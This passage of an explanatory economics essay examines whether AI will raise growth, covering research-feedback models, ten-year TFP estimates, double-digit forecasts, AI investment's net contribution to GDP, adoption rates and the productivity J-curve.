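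The point about bottlenecks is weaker than it looks, because inventors had the same incentives in the past and the historical automation rate already includes their efforts. The objections about research are stronger. Raising φ from −2 to −1 would increase Φ by half, which would take even the slower simulation well past the threshold for explosive growth. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to model, and nobody has yet measured a rise in φ due to AI.

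### Feedback within research

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2025) study this kind of feedback directly. They leave out weak links and ask how automated AI research would change the diminishing returns that normally slow research down. Jones and Tonetti cite their work among the arguments for explosive growth.

Jones's equation can illustrate the idea. Suppose AI does a share *a* of research, and the amount of AI research grows in proportion to the level of technology. If people and AI can substitute for each other fairly easily, past discoveries help new ones in two ways, and φ + aλ in effect replaces φ. Growth accelerates once that sum exceeds 1. Jones puts φ at about 0.8 for semiconductors, so if λ is 1, AI would need to do only a little more than 20% of the research. For the economy as a whole, with φ at −2, even complete automation would raise the sum only to −1. Explosive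 growth would then require further feedback, such as spending growing output on more research equipment.

This makes the conditions for explosive growth much easier to meet in a few fast-moving fields than in the whole economy. It also shows why weak links matter. The calculation for semiconductors assumes that more AI research can make up for a lack of human research. If research tasks are weak links, fully automating 20% of them gives only a limited gain, because the other 80% then limits progress. Jones's example is that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The failures of AI agents in open-ended research are consistent with this, since engineering was not what held them back.

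Supporters of the feedback argument can reply that choosing a question is also a cognitive task, and that AI may learn to do it. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for this. Once the last weak links disappear, the feedback dominates and growth can become explosive. Supporters of the two approaches disagree more about how much partial automation could raise growth than about whether full automation would cause explosive growth.

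### Estimates for the next ten years

Other economists have avoided simulating the distant future and estimated only the next decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise TFP by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. As Liang (2026), in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, explains, the method is a simple multiplication:

gain in TFP = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks.

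Acemoglu's 2024 paper put the affected tasks at about 4.6% of the economy and the average saving at about 14%, which gives 0.66%.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same framework but read the evidence differently, and estimated that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth. That would leave TFP about 7% higher after ten years, more than ten times Acemoglu's gain. The share of tasks affected and the saving on each are both uncertain, and because the two are multiplied, errors in them compound. If AI affected 20% of tasks and saved 35% on each, the gain would also be 7%. Acemoglu's figures also rely on experiments with early language models. AI can do far more now, which makes the low estimate harder to defend, although greater capability doesn't establish how many firms will use AI or how much they will save.

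Aghion and Bunel also used history to estimate that AI would raise yearly productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points over the next decade if it followed the pattern of the electricity wave of the 1920s or the computer wave of the late 1990s. This is a reasonable guide to what a successful general-purpose technology can add in its best years. But it is based on periods when productivity surged, after both technologies had already spent decades spreading. An estimate based on computers in the 1970s would be much lower.

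Neither Acemoglu's estimate nor Aghion and Bunel's covers the long-run growth rate. An extra 0.7 percentage points of growth from AI could fade, as the surge from computers did, leaving output higher but growing no faster than before.

### Forecasts of double-digit growth

People who work in AI often expect much faster growth. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects some of their predictions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more within a decade, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for the economy to double during the 2030s, perhaps repeatedly.

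Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively, but think annual economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, and leave open what might happen by 2080. Their baseline is more than twice the long-run growth rate of US income per person. If it lasted, it would be a larger acceleration than any that trend-break tests have found in the United States since 1870.

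*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out what different rates of AI progress would mean for the economy by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, output grows by 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The paper does not attach probabilities to these scenarios, and the 15% figure comes from assuming very fast automation.

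They also surveyed American adults, whose opinions varied widely. The median answers matched a middle scenario in which output rises by 8% by 2030 and employment in cognitive work falls by 4%. The 8% is presumably on top of ordinary growth, since four years of growth at 2% would add about that much. The survey measured the expectations of the public, not those of economists or experienced forecasters.

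The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the scenarios. According to a note in a Chinese translation of the journal article, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), Jones went on leave from Stanford to become a paid Anthropic employee on 30 June 2026, after completing the paper. In the article, Jones suggests that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links, but expects this to take decades.

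Some researchers use the historical comparisons as limits for their growth assumptions. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) assumes that income per person will grow about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century if AI resembles earlier information technology, and 4.1% in 2100 if it resembles an industrial revolution. Without AI, growth in the model falls to 1.8%. These rates are inputs to the study, so they add no independent evidence about growth.

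Forecasts of the fastest growth will be the easiest to test. At 15% a year, output doubles in about five years, which would be obvious without a trend-break test. Forecasts of slower growth will take much longer to tell apart. After ten years, an economy growing at 2.3% a year is only about 3% larger than one growing at 2%, and a single recession could hide that difference.

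## AI's effect on output and productivity so far

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), which raised the first estimate of 3.4%. Output rose by about 1.1% in those three months, which would amount to 4.3% growth if the pace lasted a year.

That rate is above the average since the late 1940s, about 3% a year, and further above the current trend, which Li (2026) puts at 2% in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*. But quarterly growth varies widely. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts rates of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth.

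Output per hour is a better guide to technology's effect. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that it had grown 2.1% over the year to the third quarter (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). In December, the bureau raised that figure to 2.4% (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). This is close to the average since 1947 of 2.2% a year. It looks like an acceleration only when compared with 2007 to 2019, when growth averaged 1.5%.

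### Building data centres

AI can raise output in two ways. A company that builds a data centre pays builders and electricians, which adds to national output at once, even if nobody ever uses the building. Using AI adds to output only if people then produce more.

Construction can't raise growth permanently, because investment adds to growth only while it is increasing. If AI investment rises from 1% to 2% of national output in a year and everything is made domestically, it adds about one percentage point to that year's growth. If it then stays at 2%, it adds almost nothing to growth in later years. Railways went through the same cycle. US railway investment grew from 0.2% of output in 1830 to a peak of 2.6% in 1854, according to the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President. Fortune (2026) cites a forecast that the largest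 cloud-computing companies would invest about $646 billion in 2026, or 2% of US output, though some of that is for things like warehouses.

Much of the equipment used for AI is imported, so spending on it adds less to American output. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported servers, output rises by only $30 million. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, added up the contributions from software, computers, data centres and power facilities, then subtracted net imports of computer equipment. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their results for two quarters. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related spending contributed 0.75 percentage points to the annual growth rate before subtracting imports and 0.14 points after. In the first quarter of 2026, it contributed 0.73 points after subtracting imports,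 about a third of the quarter's growth.

Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, reaches a similar share for the year to mid-2026. Investment in computers and software accounted for 44% of growth before subtracting imports and 36% after, once data-centre construction was included. Knightley rounds this down to a third because some of the spending is unrelated to AI. With output growing about 2% a year, a third is roughly 0.7 percentage points.

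Estimates for 2025 vary more. For the first three quarters, they range from 0.3 points, in a calculation quoted by Fortune, to 0.97 points, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis figure cited in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026). The White House estimates 1.3 points for the first half of the year and does not mention subtracting imports.

Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026. But in the revised data, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Although this comparison leaves out data-centre construction, it suggests that AI equipment directly explains little of the quarter's 4.3% growth.

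Even the net figures don't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI, because the workers and money used for AI might have gone to other projects. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that data centres are taking construction workers from other projects, and notes that investment in other structures has been falling since the start of 2025. Goldman Sachs economists quoted by Axios agree that data centres draw in resources, but estimate that higher borrowing costs caused by AI debt have cut other investment by perhaps $10 billion, a tiny amount.

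By contrast, Knightley estimates that rising share prices have increased consumer spending by about 0.44% of national output, assuming that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth. This probably overstates AI's effect, because it treats the whole $33 trillion rise in household financial wealth since late 2022 as due to AI.

### Gains from using AI

The White House chapter also lists forecasts of how much AI will eventually raise output. Over ten years, they range from Acemoglu's 0.9–1.6% to 20–45% in a paper from the Bank for International Settlements. All but one are forecasts of a level effect. The chapter argues that the 1.3-point boost from investment in early 2025 seems to rule out the lowest forecasts.

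Growth at an annual rate of 1.3% for six months raises output by about 0.65%, less than even the lowest forecast. More importantly, the forecasts concern what people can produce with AI. Spending on data centres is weak evidence of that, because a country could spend 2% of its output on AI equipment that turned out to be nearly useless.

There is much less direct evidence of gains from using AI. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that US labour productivity grew by about 2.5% a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, compared with 1.2% in 2010–2019. Productivity tended to grow faster in industries where more firms used AI, and adoption accounted for 19% of the variation in growth between industries. But adoption accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry added to the national increase in productivity growth. Manufacturing's contribution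 rose by more than the information sector's, although the information sector uses AI more.

The gains were also concentrated. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries by their contributions and found that gains and losses cancelled out across the bottom 64% of the economy, so the other 36% supplied all the net growth. This could be an early stage of AI's spread, or a few industries doing well for other reasons. Other reasons are more likely for at least the start of the pick-up, because it began in the second half of 2022 and ChatGPT wasn't released until 30 November of that year.

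Productivity gains can also be estimated from the time workers save. AI CERTs' *Fed Study Finds GenAI Savings Boost 1.3% U.S. Productivity* reports a St. Louis Fed estimate that generative AI saves 1.6% of all working hours, enough to have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. Spread over three years, that would be about 0.4 percentage points a year. This is an upper estimate because it relies on workers' own reports and assumes they use the saved time to produce more. A programmer who finishes code early, for example, may still have to wait for someone to review it.

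Soto and colleagues tested whether productivity growth had diverged between sectors with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in the highly exposed sectors, but it had done so before too, and the trends had stayed fairly consistent. Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, likewise found no strong evidence yet of a shift. The gain from using AI so far could plausibly range from almost nothing to a few tenths of a percentage point a year.

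### How quickly AI has spread

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. According to the White House, the share using it to produce goods or services rose from less than 4% in 2023 to about 10% in September 2025. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census figures showing that a quarter of businesses were using AI by late 2026. Some of that increase may come from counting more kinds of use.

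Workers report more AI use than firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. Comparisons with earlier technologies depend heavily on which of these figures is used.

The closest comparison between generative AI and personal computers is the share of workers who use them at all in their jobs. In US census surveys, about 25% of workers used a computer at work in 1984 and 37% in 1989, eight years after IBM launched its PC. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that generative AI had also reached 37% of workers by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT came out. The 1980s surveys included terminals connected to mainframes, so personal computers alone spread even more slowly.

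Electricity spread even more slowly, reaching about half of American homes by the mid-1920s, more than forty years after the Pearl Street power station opened. Rubinton and Patro report that 55% of Americans were using generative AI by August 2025. But homes had to wait for power lines and wiring, while most people could use ChatGPT on a phone they already owned.

Historians measure electricity's spread in factories by its share of total power used, but AI has no established equivalent. A firm that uses AI once to write an advertisement counts as an adopter in the Census survey, whereas a factory with one electric motor barely affected electricity's share of power. So although AI has clearly reached people faster than either technology, nobody has shown that firms are reorganising around it faster.

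### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation may distort productivity statistics, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Retraining staff and redesigning jobs are investments that cost money now and pay off later, but national accounts mostly treat them as ordinary running costs. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are making these investments and too high when they pay off.

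Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For two years, five of them stop their usual work to reorganise the business around AI. They then go back to their old jobs, and the new procedures let the firm produce three extra units a year.

| Year | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Output including the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
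| 2 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 103 | 103 |

In the official figures, labour productivity falls by 5% in the first year and jumps by 8.4% in the third, but the true changes are zero and 3%. Total factor productivity (TFP) is also misleading, because the three extra units are the return on ten units of earlier investment, and statisticians who did not count that investment will record them as a rise in efficiency. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

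The error can be large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher than the official figure if uncounted investment related to computers and software had been included. They estimated that investment partly from firms' stock-market values, a method that would be risky during an AI boom in which investors may be overpaying.

Uncounted investment lowers measured productivity growth only when it rises as a share of output. If firms spend the same share every year, measured productivity is too low but its growth rate is about right. Uncounted investment would have to rise by 1.5% of national output to lower measured growth by half a percentage point a year for three years. That is about $480 billion a year, or three-quarters of the cloud companies' forecast investment for 2026. Firms may be spending that much on reorganisation,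 but it is a lot for the quarter of businesses that use AI, many of them only lightly.

The J-curve is hard to test early on, because a technology with little effect would also produce weak productivity figures at first. BMO, a Canadian bank, reports that the US Congressional Budget Office expects generative AI to add only about 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Several kinds of data could help to tell a small effect like that from a large delayed one:

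- **Hours spent on reorganisation.** Surveys could ask firms how much staff time goes on retraining and redesigning work. If the answer is very little, there isn't much hidden investment to pay off.
- **Results by date of adoption.** If the J-curve is right, firms that reorganised in 2023 should improve before those that started in 2026, even in the same industry. If the effect is small, early adopters should gain little however long they wait.
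- **The gap between industries.** Productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI should pull further ahead of growth elsewhere, and by more than it did before 2022.

The second would be the most convincing, though better-managed firms may both adopt AI early and grow faster anyway, so researchers would need to compare each firm with its own earlier record. They would also have to set a date by which the gains should appear. Otherwise, a supporter of the J-curve could always say the gains were still to come.

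### Why a few years of data are not enough

Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that a modest change in its average is hard to see. Suppose yearly growth typically differs from its long-run average by 1.5 percentage points, and each year is independent of the last. The number of years needed for a lasting rise to stand out at the usual 95% level is then roughly

years = (1.96 × 1.5 / rise in growth)².

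A rise of half a percentage point in annual productivity growth would take about 35 years to confirm, a rise of one point about nine years, and a rise of three points only one year. AI has been widely used at work for barely three years, which is too short a time to confirm a rise of one point or less. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* makes a similar point about the recent combination of solid growth and little hiring, since output has grown at least two points faster than employment in nearly a third of years since 1950.

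Revisions to productivity data add to the uncertainty. Between November and December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%. Earlier in the year, lower estimates of hours worked and one more quarter of data had raised the estimate of average growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. That 0.2-point increase is half the 0.4 points a year implied by the St. Louis Fed's upper estimate.

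Abdelrahman and Foerster see a resemblance to the early 1990s, when similarly mixed signals preceded the surge in productivity from computers. But economists remember those signals because a surge followed. Judging how encouraging mixed signals are would also require counting the times when no surge followed.

Even a confirmed pick-up might last no longer than the computer surge did. Philippon estimates that the 1830 break in British growth would have taken about twenty years to recognise. With the same delay, economists would not recognise a break in 2022 until the early 2040s, although a much larger acceleration would show up sooner.
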